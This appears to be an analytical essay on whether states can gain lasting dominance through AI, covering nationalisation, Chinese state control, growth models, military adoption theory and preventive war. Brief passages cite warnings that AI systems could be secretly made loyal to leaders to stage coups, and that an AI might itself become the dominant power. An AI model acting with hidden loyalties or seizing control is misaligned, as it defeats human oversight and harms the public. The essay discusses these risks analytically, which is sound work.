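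Security clearances let the government control people by refusing classified information to anyone it has not cleared. Aschenbrenner's project would extend this to strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. But a private laboratory's discoveries are not usually classified. American law makes an exception for nuclear weapons, whose design information counts as secret from the moment someone produces it. There is no similar rule for AI, so the government would need a contract with the laboratory or a new law.

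Licensing would let the government decide who may train or release a model. The United States has no general licence of this kind. A June 2026 executive order provides for a government preview of certain powerful models before any other partner sees them, but the preview is voluntary and the threshold for inclusion is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. But Leicht says the government accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 only after long negotiations over its safeguards, so practice may already be closer to licensing than the law is. The same safeguards would not satisfy officials if the model's weights were open, because users could remove them through further training.

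Equity stakes have attracted the most political attention. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership of half of the large AI companies. A small non-voting stake would give the government money but almost no control, which is what Kalash favors. He would put the shares in a separate public fund, because a government that is a firm's shareholder, customer and regulator has little reason to investigate it aggressively. A "golden share", which usually carries a veto over certain decisions, would give the state more power. Leicht argued in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that offering the government equity or golden shares would backfire.

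Outright nationalisation would go furthest and face the clearest legal barrier. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise an AI firm, but the Constitution would require fair compensation. The researchers could still resign, and the government might then struggle to improve on the models it had acquired.

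### Control without ownership in China

The Chinese government can do much of this without owning the firms. Bremmer, like Segal, thinks the Communist Party is in command. Segal thinks the stable relationship between government and firms gives China an advantage over the United States, where the two are still fighting over terms.

The best evidence that the party can overrule a large private firm comes from outside AI. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. The following year a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. This arrangement probably gives the state more influence than the American government would get from a non-voting 5 percent stake in OpenAI.

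The party's advantage is that it can tell AI developers what to work on without first persuading a court that a law from the 1950s applies to AI models. This does not guarantee that it will get the AI it wants, because it cannot ensure a supply of foreign chips or be certain that officials will choose the right research.

### Should governments have control?

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against both full government ownership and "soft" nationalisation, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In his view, competition and business failure show which ideas work, whereas a government that owns part of the industry has to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address AI's risks through general regulation and its profits through broad taxes. The Competitive Enterprise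 Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* adds the political objection that the greatest danger is an AI aligned with those in power.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and does not want a few very rich men to control it. He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that by his account would have regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He also points to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He says that outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to raise the firms' value, and that either is a reason to distrust the people in charge.

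Thierer's argument is strongest for ordinary products, where a bad decision costs money and a competitor can do better. It is less reassuring if a single mistake could be catastrophic. Ackerman's evidence gives good reasons to distrust the firms, but nationalisation also requires some trust in the government that takes over. Aschenbrenner thinks this trust is reasonable because governments already have enough weapons to seize power, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for centuries. By contrast, he argues, the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

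Advanced AI might weaken that protection. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and then stage a coup without human supporters. The leaders of AI projects could do something similar by secretly making the systems they sell loyal to them. A general can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will do so only if someone has trained it to. Cotra's proposal that AI should obey the law rather than its maker would therefore be just as important if its maker were the government.

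## The case that the first state ahead will dominate

Suppose a government gains control of the most capable AI, through its own project or through firms that do what it asks. Some writers think other states would then have lost for good, because even a small lead would grow until its holder could defeat or overrule everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, and find it in the writings of Aschenbrenner and of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

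The argument has four steps, which rest on different assumptions:

1. A state gains a small lead in AI. This assumes that the state can direct the firms that actually hold the lead, and can stop spies from copying their work.
2. AI systems take over AI research and enlarge the lead. This assumes that automated research is much faster than human research, and that rivals cannot automate their own soon enough to keep up.
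3. The lead becomes wealth and weapons. This assumes that factories and armed forces can put inventions to use almost as fast as AI produces them.
4. The state uses its advantage before others catch up. This assumes that its leaders are willing, that no rival attacks first, and that the AI stays under its operators' control.

Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 70 percent likely if the earlier ones happen should give the whole chain only a 24 percent chance. The figures are invented, but they show how a person can find every step plausible and still expect no state to dominate. Any government would still find a 24 percent chance of losing its independence alarming.

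### What counts as a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", and asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain one. The project might belong to a state or a firm, and the AI itself might end up holding the advantage.

This is a demanding standard. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a state meets it depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may also need to be safe from any existing or future attack. Russia, for example, can devastate any country with nuclear weapons but cannot dominate the world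 with them. But a state would not need most of the world's output to qualify. Superiority over a few major armed forces might be enough.

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on how quickly AI improves. If it goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish that change before its nearest rival begins. If the change takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Cotra says the leading American firms are only a few months apart, so one of them could finish alone only if the change took less time than that. A state whose foreign rivals are further behind could finish alone even if the change were somewhat slower.

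Anthropic once made a version of this forecast in a pitch deck to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote. The company said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those later cycles have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

### How a lead of months could be decisive

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, by comparing a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

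He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, so the comparison with the Gulf War holds up. He goes further in his best-known claim, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. But at ten times the normal pace, as in Cotra's example, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress. For it to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance at 80 times its normal pace.

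Aschenbrenner also argues for this claim in a way that does not require a whole new generation of weapons. A few months might separate AI at about human level from AI that is far superhuman, and the better system might be able to hack into a rival's armed forces and shut them down before its owner had deployed it widely. He also mentions small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and new biological weapons. This argument relies less on factories, but a few untested weapons would have to work the first time against a state that probably knows it is behind.

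He even expects that the leading state could disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks the defender could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

The Gulf War is also better evidence that a technological lead can win a war than that it can let the winner rule the loser. The coalition stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. When the United States occupied the country in 2003, its technological lead did not prevent years of insurgency. A state that wanted to rule its rivals would need some way to police them. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robotic police who never disobey, but he is warning about dictators using them at home.

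Aschenbrenner admits that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow this down, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike AI. He also warns that the winner might not be American, because China can build power stations faster and might steal the algorithms or the model weights. He has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Aschenbrenner, 2024).

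### Dominance through growth alone

A state might also come to dominate without fighting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human labour now limits industrial growth, because extra machines are of little use without people to work with them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, factories could build more factories. In one of their examples, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are used for this. The stock of factories then grows by 75 percent every two years, or about 32 percent a year.

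Growth like this would quickly change the ranking of states. Suppose a state starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, and its output grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. It starts out producing one-third as much as the rest of the world combined, and that ratio rises by a factor of about 1.26 (1.30 ÷ 1.03) each year. The state would match the rest of the world's output once the ratio tripled, after about 4.7 years, and produce ten times as much once the ratio grew thirtyfold, after about 14.6 years.

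All of these growth rates are assumptions, and other assumptions give very different results:

| Leader's yearly growth | Yearly growth of the rest | Years until the leader equals the rest combined | Years until it has ten times their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| 30% | 15% | 9.0 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 3% | 16.7 | 51.7 |
| 30% | 3% for five years, then 30% | 4.7 | never |

If other countries learn to grow as fast after five years, the leader's share settles at about 52 percent of world output. The leader would be by far the richest state, but the others together would be nearly as rich and could still oppose it. Dominating through faster growth therefore depends on keeping the technology from spreading for well over five years, even though other countries would have strong reasons to buy, copy or steal it.

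MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they are describing physical expansion, such as more factories, which may not raise GDP by as much. Farming became much more productive in the twentieth century, but its share of the American economy shrank to less than one percent because people did not want to buy that much more food. This difference may matter less for comparing the power of states than for economics, since a state with vast numbers of factories could use them to make weapons.

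MacAskill and Moorhouse also show how a leader could pull away from rivals on the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts later stays behind by a constant ratio. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio widens. In their toy model, the follower's output at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is always one unit of time further along the same curve. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. This is one way a lead could reinforce itself, as in RAND's decisive economic advantage.

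In the same model, the follower can catch up once growth stops accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry to reach a plateau eventually, though a very high one. A follower on the same path would reach that plateau one unit of time after the leader, and the gap would close. A lead in growth alone would bring lasting dominance only if the leader used its wealth to secure it while the gap was wide.

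Their examples of what the leading state could do are mostly commercial or legal. It could buy up rare earths and the best sites for power stations before others saw their value, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. It could cover parts of the high seas with solar farms, or put them in space, where the law is unclear and removing them would be difficult. It could use its temporary influence to write international rules that suit it. These moves would make catching up expensive, but some depend on other states respecting the patents and leaving the solar farms alone.

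A state with slightly worse AI models might still win by growing faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if any country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. They think authoritarian governments might do this more easily, because they can force a higher savings rate and ignore environmental rules.

### Why a state would use its advantage

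The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it proposed international control of atomic energy rather than using the bombs to take over the world. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could easily outvote the Soviet side, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. The article also reports Bostrom's view that people hold back from exploiting such advantages partly because they are wary of risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and that an AI system might not share this caution.

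The atomic case is only partly reassuring. The United States had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army, so American leaders may have held back because they could not be sure of winning. A state with a decisive advantage would have less to fear.

The theory of *offensive realism* gives reasons to expect such a leader to act. Defense.info's *Realism in an Age of Uncertainty* sets out the five assumptions made by its best-known advocate, John Mearsheimer: the system is anarchic, as in Waltz's theory, and the great powers all have some ability to attack, cannot be certain of one another's future intentions, want above all to survive, and act rationally. If any rival might turn hostile later, the safest course is to become as strong as possible now. Mearsheimer therefore expects states to tip the balance of power in their own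 favour whenever they can, rather than mostly try to preserve it, as Waltz does.

Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies this theory to AI and discusses Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. An offensive realist has good reason to doubt that a state would keep to this principle. A government that could gain hegemony through AI would have to trust its rivals not to seek it first, which is unsafe in an anarchic system.

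Mearsheimer thought states could realistically dominate only their own region, because oceans make it hard to project military power. He allowed an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority, which Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide. Oceans also don't block software. *Great power cyberpolitics and global cyberhegemony*, which tests offensive realism on American policy, finds that the United States already seeks global hegemony in cyberspace.

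Many writers who take the AI race seriously prefer a milder theory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), attribute the competition to insecurity and deny that it comes from a desire for dominance. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), treat states as *defensive realists*, which mainly want to prevent threats to their survival. They point out that American advocates of racing usually say they want to stop an adversary from getting superintelligence first.

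In practice the difference between these motives may be small. Carayannis and Draper (2023), drawing on Horowitz, describe a state that reaches AGI first, prevents anyone else from building it and then establishes global domination. A purely defensive state might stop after preventing others from building AGI. But to do that, it would have to keep inspecting or disabling every serious AI project in the world, and other governments would find that hard to distinguish from domination.

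### Leading other states or ruling them

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains why uneven growth tends to remake the international order. The rules of an order mostly suit the states that were strongest when it began. As another state grows faster, changing those rules becomes easier and more rewarding for it, so it pushes until further change is no longer worthwhile. In Gilpin's account, a great war has usually decided who writes the new rules. The shifts he studied often took generations, but in the example of 30 percent growth, one state would overtake the rest of the world combined in under five years, leaving diplomats very little time to bargain.

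Gilpin also expected dominance to decline over time, because defending an order becomes more expensive and the leader's technology spreads to others. Anyone who predicts lasting AI dominance has to explain why this would not happen again. The best explanation is probably that AI would make control cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an automated army or bureaucracy could stay loyal indefinitely, and that a regime could store and copy its values much as religions have preserved their scriptures.

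Gilpin distinguished a change in who governs the international system from a change in the kind of units that make it up. The distinction helps decide whether an AI winner would end anarchy. A state with ten times everyone else's output would govern the system in Gilpin's sense, but other states could still refuse its demands, build weapons and form alliances, however poor their chances. Anarchy would end only if the winner became the authority Waltz said was missing, able to enforce agreements and overrule any state. Bostrom calls such a world order a *singleton*, in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, think a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy.

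Amodei hopes for something in between. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he imagines that democracies could turn a lead in AI into an "eternal 1991", keeping the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. But anarchy among states persisted after 1991. The United States was far stronger than any other country, yet it failed to stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from later testing nuclear weapons. To make their lead permanent, the democracies would have to be much better at stopping rivals from building comparable AI.

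Aschenbrenner proposes to do this by agreement. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on who may build superintelligence. China would keep its government and borders, but if AI had become the main source of power, whoever decided which states could have it would hold the most important kind of control over them.

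States might also escape anarchy without one state dominating. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably bind their automated armies to obey a treaty, or set up independent "treaty bots" to enforce it. These machines would provide the enforcement that anarchy lacks, as long as both sides could check what the machines would do.

The winner might not be a state. Cotra fears it could be a firm, and if people lost control of the system altogether, Rendall and colleagues write, the AI "might itself become the hierarch". Even if a state won the race, Amadori and colleagues doubt it could count on staying stable at home.

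## The case that power goes to the states that adopt AI most widely

Research on how technology spreads casts doubt on one step in the case for dominance, that a lead in AI quickly turns into wealth and weapons. Horowitz studies how armed forces adopt new technology, and Ding studies how economies do. If they are right, a government that controls the world's best laboratory could still lose ground to one whose factories, ministries and army make better use of slightly older models.

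### What an innovation demands of an army

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change their recruiting, training and operations to suit it. He called this *adoption-capacity theory*. The theory covers only major changes in how leading armed forces fight, so a new machine does not count until someone has worked out how to use it.

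The money needed to adopt a technology depends mostly on the cost of each unit, and falls if the technology also has civilian uses. The organisational side is harder to measure. According to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz used three signs that a force can change: it defines its job broadly, spends money on experiments, and is young. He expected older organisations to be more rigid, and counted age from the state's last change of regime or last defeat in a major war.

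Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing ranking of states, while cheap ones threaten the states at the top. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation are slow to copy, so whoever masters them first keeps the advantage for longer. But the richest state may not be the first to master them, because its armed forces have usually organised themselves around the methods that made it strong. Horowitz tested these claims on four cases:

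| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | high | high | The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed; most states chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
| Nuclear weapons | high | low | They widened the gap between major powers and others, then became easier to acquire as costs fell |
| Battleships | medium | medium | Germany gained on Britain after a period of inferiority |
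| Suicide bombing | low | high | Al-Qaeda adopted it; the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

The battleship case shows how a leader's past success can become a burden. *Dreadnought*-type battleships were so much better than their predecessors that older ships lost much of their value. As Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains, Germany had no large, outdated fleet to remake or abandon. Suicide bombing shows the effect of organisation most clearly because it costs very little. Older groups could afford it, but they had succeeded with other methods and would have had to change a great deal to use it.

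The Yale review identifies a serious problem with this theory, which is that Horowitz never quite defines organisational capacity. A historian may therefore conclude that an army had the capacity because it succeeded, which explains nothing. The review also objects that he neglects how badly a state wants the innovation. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being very poor, while South Korea gave up its nuclear programme after the United States extended its protection. Horowitz replied that strong motives can explain who tries to adopt an innovation but are much worse at explaining who succeeds. That seems right for carriers but is less convincing for nuclear weapons, which are useful even in small numbers and to an unremarkable army.

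### Why commercial AI should spread faster

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in his 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He was writing about narrow systems, each of which does one kind of task. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, he expected commercial AI to spread faster than purely military AI.

Railways are his main civilian example. They let nineteenth-century armies move and supply forces much faster. But merchants also wanted to ship goods, so companies built dense networks in many countries, and no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. By contrast, stealth aircraft are expensive, complicated and useless to civilians, so few states have managed to copy them.

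Commercial AI should spread more like the railways did, because companies sell it abroad, competitors imitate whatever makes money, and researchers publish their methods. In 2015, for example, Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of computing power, but running the finished system takes much less, so a state that could never have trained it may still be able to use it.

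If everyone can get roughly the same technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it best. In the mid-nineteenth century, all European countries gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them. In 1940 the British, French and Germans all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together and won the Battle of France.

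Horowitz also described a future in which the most important military AI has no civilian equivalent. One example might be a system that coordinates an entire battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, would need extra protection against hacking and deception before an army could rely on it. Rivals would have to steal such systems or reinvent them, so the first state to adopt them could keep its lead longer. Competition would then stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia, and most other states would fall further behind.

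Events since 2018 favour the first scenario for AI models, because firms now make nearly all the notable ones. They are weaker evidence about the systems that armies build around those models with secret data and their own weapons. A state might therefore lose its lead in models quickly but keep its lead in military systems much longer.

The two stages also favour different states. Training a frontier model is very expensive but barely disturbs an army's routines, so it suits rich states. Rebuilding a headquarters around the model is cheaper but disrupts many careers. Horowitz noted that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had hesitated to invest in drones. The US Navy chose a drone that refuels crewed aircraft over an advanced armed one. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, was easier to introduce because it threatened nobody's status. On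 this theory, smaller armed forces with money but too few recruits, such as those of Australia and Israel, have an opportunity to gain from AI.

Horowitz doubted that AGI would change this. He thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead that it could secure its advantage before others caught up. But he treated AGI as outside the article's scope and wrote only a few sentences about it, so his judgement is a weak answer to Aschenbrenner or Bostrom. His theory is much more useful for understanding AI that armies can already buy.

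### Spreading a technology through a whole economy

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about economic power and focuses on *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity. These keep improving for a long time and become most valuable after people have changed many other things to suit them. Nearly every sector of the economy can potentially adopt them, as Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. A country that spreads them well can therefore become more productive throughout its economy.

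The usual rival explanation is that great powers rise by dominating *leading sectors*, a few new industries that grow very fast. On that view, the country that innovates first collects most of the profits while it still has a near-monopoly, so the gains come early and from a small part of the economy. Ding expects the gains to come decades later, from many ordinary industries, and to go to the country that adopts most widely. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), summarising Ding, gives the example of electricity, which transformed American productivity only decades after engineers invented the dynamo, once factories had changed their layouts and workers had learned new methods.

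Ding thinks that countries differ mainly in their supply of engineering skills. A country needs many competent engineers who can adapt the technology to a brewery or a shipyard, along with common standards and close links between universities and firms. Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, concludes that governments should train large numbers of engineers and accept that no country can monopolise AI.

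Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. The first made Britain the leading economy between about 1780 and 1840, ahead of France and the Netherlands. In the leading-sector account, this rise came mostly from cotton textiles. Ding attributes most of it to the spread of machinery across many industries, which came later and fits the timing better. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, repair and improve machines.

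Britain also tried to protect its advantage by stopping skilled steam engineers from emigrating. According to Masoud, the policy largely failed, because workers left anyway and industry spread abroad. The policy is perhaps the closest historical parallel to today's controls on AI technology, although a chip factory is harder to move than a skilled worker.

The second case, from about 1870 to 1914, is the best evidence for Ding. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, although Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, and was very strong in electrical equipment. If leading sectors decided the matter, Germany should have overtaken Britain instead. Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained large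 numbers of mechanical engineers, and the industry agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws.

The third case is Japan, which many people in the late twentieth century expected to overtake the United States because its firms led in consumer electronics and memory chips. But Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that the United States spread computers through its economy more effectively, partly because its universities trained far more people in software.

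The economic historian Frey (2025) explains the Japanese case differently in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. Japan was very good at improving production, and by 1980 its car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of its industrial research went into better processes. In Frey's view, Japan stalled when the centre of innovation moved to software, because its closely coordinated companies were bad at exploring new ideas. The United States did better partly because antitrust action against IBM and AT&T made it easier for new companies to compete.

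Both explanations could be partly true, but they imply different priorities for governments. Ding's implies that a government should train people to use AI, while Frey's implies that it should worry more about a few firms, or the state itself, deciding which ideas get tried. Frey thinks both China and the United States are becoming too centralised.

Ding also relies on only three cases, and the countries differed in much more than their engineers. The United States had a large domestic market and plentiful natural resources, which would have helped its manufacturers whatever its colleges taught. Economic leadership also does not quickly become military power. The United States had the world's largest economy well before 1914 but kept a small army. Ding's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that dominating a few glamorous industries is enough than for the idea that engineering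 skills are the deciding factor.

### How a late starter can overtake

The speed of adoption can matter more than the starting date. Suppose state A begins using a new AI system at once and brings it into another 2 percent of its economy each year, while state B starts a year later but adds 5 percent a year. B catches up with A 20 months after A began, when each has reached about 3.3 percent of its economy. After five years, A is at 10 percent and B is at 20 percent.

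The result depends heavily on the difference between the two speeds. If B adds 3 percent a year rather than 5, it needs three years to catch up. If B adds 5 percent but starts three years late, it needs five. If the speeds are the same, B does not catch up until A has no more of its economy left to convert.

The example also leaves out the reasons the first-mover argument is plausible. A might use its head start to improve the technology, adopt it faster and refuse to sell the best version to B. That lead would be dangerous even if B had better engineers. But A would have to protect it for at least 20 months, and ideally indefinitely, while B copied what it could and perhaps relied on open-weight models. A might also be a much bigger country, in which case it could have more AI in use even after B had adopted AI across a larger share of its own economy.

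### Who is adopting AI fastest?

The share of American businesses that report using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular surveys rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, about 6 percentage points a year, half of American businesses would use AI in a little under five years, but growth probably won't be linear, because adoption often follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens.

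The figure also measures how many firms use AI rather than how well they use it. A company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can count as a user, and so can a company that has redesigned its production line. Ding's theory is mostly about companies of the second kind, and a national survey could show rapid adoption for years before there were many of them.

China's position is less clear. Experts at an October 2025 conference argued that the country that spreads AI best would probably win the competition and that China was ahead by this measure, according to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. The experts pointed to greater public trust in AI, more widespread digital services and government incentives for ministries and industry to adopt AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests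 that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI at scale, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

Ding has been much less impressed by China. In his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he said that China looked far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its ability to spread technologies. In his book the following year, he still thought the United States was better placed to develop the skills that AI requires.

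Ding and the conference experts disagree partly because they were measuring different things. Ding was judging China's general capacity to absorb new technology, while the experts were looking at its current push to adopt AI, which the government strongly favours. A government can order every ministry to install an AI system more easily than it can make the staff good at using it. But a country may also adopt AI faster than its record with earlier technologies suggests. The experts' reasons show that China has favourable conditions for adoption, which is weaker evidence than a count of the firms that have adopted AI. A Chinese survey that asked the Census Bureau's question in the same way would help a lot.

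Masoud cites better figures on which country's models people choose elsewhere, from a RAND analysis of language model use worldwide. It found that China's share of the global market rose from about 3 percent to about 13 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The gains were largest in developing countries and those with closer ties to China, including Russia and countries in Africa, the Middle East and South America. They were smaller in NATO members and other countries aligned with the United States.

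These figures matter for China's power, though they do not show how widely Chinese firms use AI. Masoud argues that a country whose systems spread abroad can also spread its technical standards and ways of governing data. The adopting country may still gain more than the supplier, since cheap foreign AI can make its hospitals and factories more productive. But it could also lose the service, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

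### If AI can replace the engineers

The most serious objection to Ding is that countries may not need a broad base of human skills to adopt advanced AI. Steam engines and electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, so every country needed people to do it. A sufficiently capable AI system could study a company's records, write the software, reorganise the work and train the staff. If it could also do the staff's jobs, few of them would need training. A country with very few engineers could then rent as many AI engineers as it could afford.

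In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding gives a partial answer. He describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and criticises American security officials for treating it as a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years. The experts at the October 2025 conference likewise expected AGI to emerge gradually. If they are right, countries will spend years using very capable systems that still need skilled people around them, and those with an early advantage in skills will have time to benefit from it. This reply depends on that forecast, and it leaves open what would happen once AI could do the engineers' work.

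A better reply is that adoption requires more than engineers. Factories also need permits, new equipment, electricity and the agreement of their workers. Hospitals need patients to trust the system and someone to accept responsibility when it makes a mistake. AI might speed up some of this, but it cannot issue permits or shorten the wait for a transformer from an overbooked supplier.

Suppose two countries want to automate similar factories. One has plenty of engineers but slow officials, and the other has few engineers but quick officials. The numbers here are invented, and they assume that AI makes the engineering work ten times as fast while everything else takes as long as before:

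| Months per factory | Many engineers, slow officials | Few engineers, quick officials |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work without AI | 15 | 30 |
| Permits, deliveries and negotiations | 9 | 3 |
| Total without AI | 24 | 33 |
| Engineering work with AI | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total with AI | 10.5 | 6 |

The country with more engineers adopts faster at first, but AI then makes the other country faster. Adoption still decides which country gets richer, so the central claim that Horowitz and Ding share holds, but Ding's explanation of who adopts fastest fails. Officials who act quickly, public trust and spare electricity would matter more than engineers, and a country could have all three without a strong tradition of engineering education.

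Even this reply has a weakness, because artificial workers need chips to run on. A country that wanted ten million of them would need an enormous amount of compute, and most of the world's compute is in the United States. American firms could rent some of it to foreigners, as they do now, if their government allowed it. If the government kept most of it at home, the United States would have the best chance of becoming the widest adopter of AI as well as its leading developer.

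## The case that rivals will block or balance a leader

If the United States kept most of its compute at home to widen its lead, Waltz would expect other governments to balance against it, but balancing takes years. A government that thought it had only months might instead try to stop the leading project through sabotage or even war. Either response could defeat a bid for dominance, because the leader needs time to turn better AI into an advantage that its rivals cannot undo.

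### Why a declining state might attack first

War harms both sides, so two rational states should usually be able to find an agreement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. Both would do better to split whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 than to fight. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states might fight anyway. One reason is that they hide how strong and determined they are, and have an incentive to bluff. Another is the *commitment problem*, which arises when a state cannot make a believable promise about what it will do later.

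A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A two-period model shows how large the expected decline must be. Suppose the two states disagree about something worth 1 in the present period and w in the later one, where w can be greater than 1 because the later period may last much longer. If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability p, suffers losses worth c, and the result settles the dispute for both periods. If it waits, its chance of winning falls by D.

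Attacking now is worth p(1 + w) − c. If the declining state keeps the peace, the most the rising state can offer it now is everything currently at stake, which is worth 1. In the later period, the two states divide the stakes according to their new strength, so the declining state gets w(p − D). It therefore attacks if

p(1 + w) − c > 1 + w(p − D),

which simplifies to

wD > 1 − p + c.

The left side is what the declining state loses later by waiting, and the right side is what it gives up now by fighting. If p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and w = 5, the right side is 0.5. The state would then attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.1, from 60 percent today to below 50 percent.

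Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will drop to 40 percent. Attacking now is worth 3.5 to it, while a lasting promise of 60 percent of the stakes would be worth 3.6. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1, that state would get 2.4 from the promise and 2.3 from a war. Both states would gain from the deal, but it would collapse in the later period, when the rising state could win 60 percent and would have no reason to accept 40.

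The result depends heavily on the cost of war. The last column of this table covers a state that does not know whether its chance of winning will stay at 60 percent or fall to zero.

| Cost of war (c) | Fall in p that makes attacking worthwhile | Probability of falling to zero that makes attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.10 | more than 17% |
| 1 | more than 0.28 | more than 47% |
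| 2 | more than 0.48 | more than 80% |
| 3 | none | none |

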